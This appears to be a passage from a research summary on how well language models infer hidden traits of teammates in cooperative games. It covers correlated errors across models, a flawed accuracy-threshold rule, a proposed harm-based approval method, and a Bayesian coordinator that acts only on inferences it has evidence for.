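Individual errors fell by nearly two thirds from the weakest model to the strongest, but joint failures fell by little more than two fifths. Three copies of Opus 5.5 were equivalent to only 1.11 independent observers. Most of the overlap in failures arises because some teammates are hard for every model to read. Reasoning for 13 times as long made Opus 5.5 no more accurate about these teammates. Teams of different models failed together somewhat less often.

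A rule of trusting any model above the threshold for independent errors would therefore have approved five language-model teams that did worse than teams giving only safe hints. GPT-5.4-mini, for instance, was right about 63% of all teammates, just above the 62% threshold for five lives. In the task with the workers, the same rule rejected five beneficial uses of language models.

Beaumaster and Schrater propose estimating the benefit from three quantities: how much harm each wrong belief does alone, how much the harm changes when two beliefs are wrong together, and how often the model gets both wrong. They measure the harm by inserting wrong beliefs into simulated games. Over 20 random divisions of the language-model data, this method never approved a clearly harmful team, while the accuracy rule approved about three per division. But the method also rejected more teams that would have helped.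 The evidence is better than usual for such a new result, because the researchers fixed 73 predictions in advance and report that 48 held and 21 failed. However, the tasks are simple, and the hidden traits are known.

Acting on fewer inferences was the most effective remedy tested. A Bayesian coordinator used convention-dependent hints only with teammates it had evidence about, and safe hints with the rest. In all 30 conditions, it beat the team that gave only safe hints. After watching one round, it gained at least 0.30 on the benefit scale, whereas acting on every inference lost between 0.18 and 0.74.
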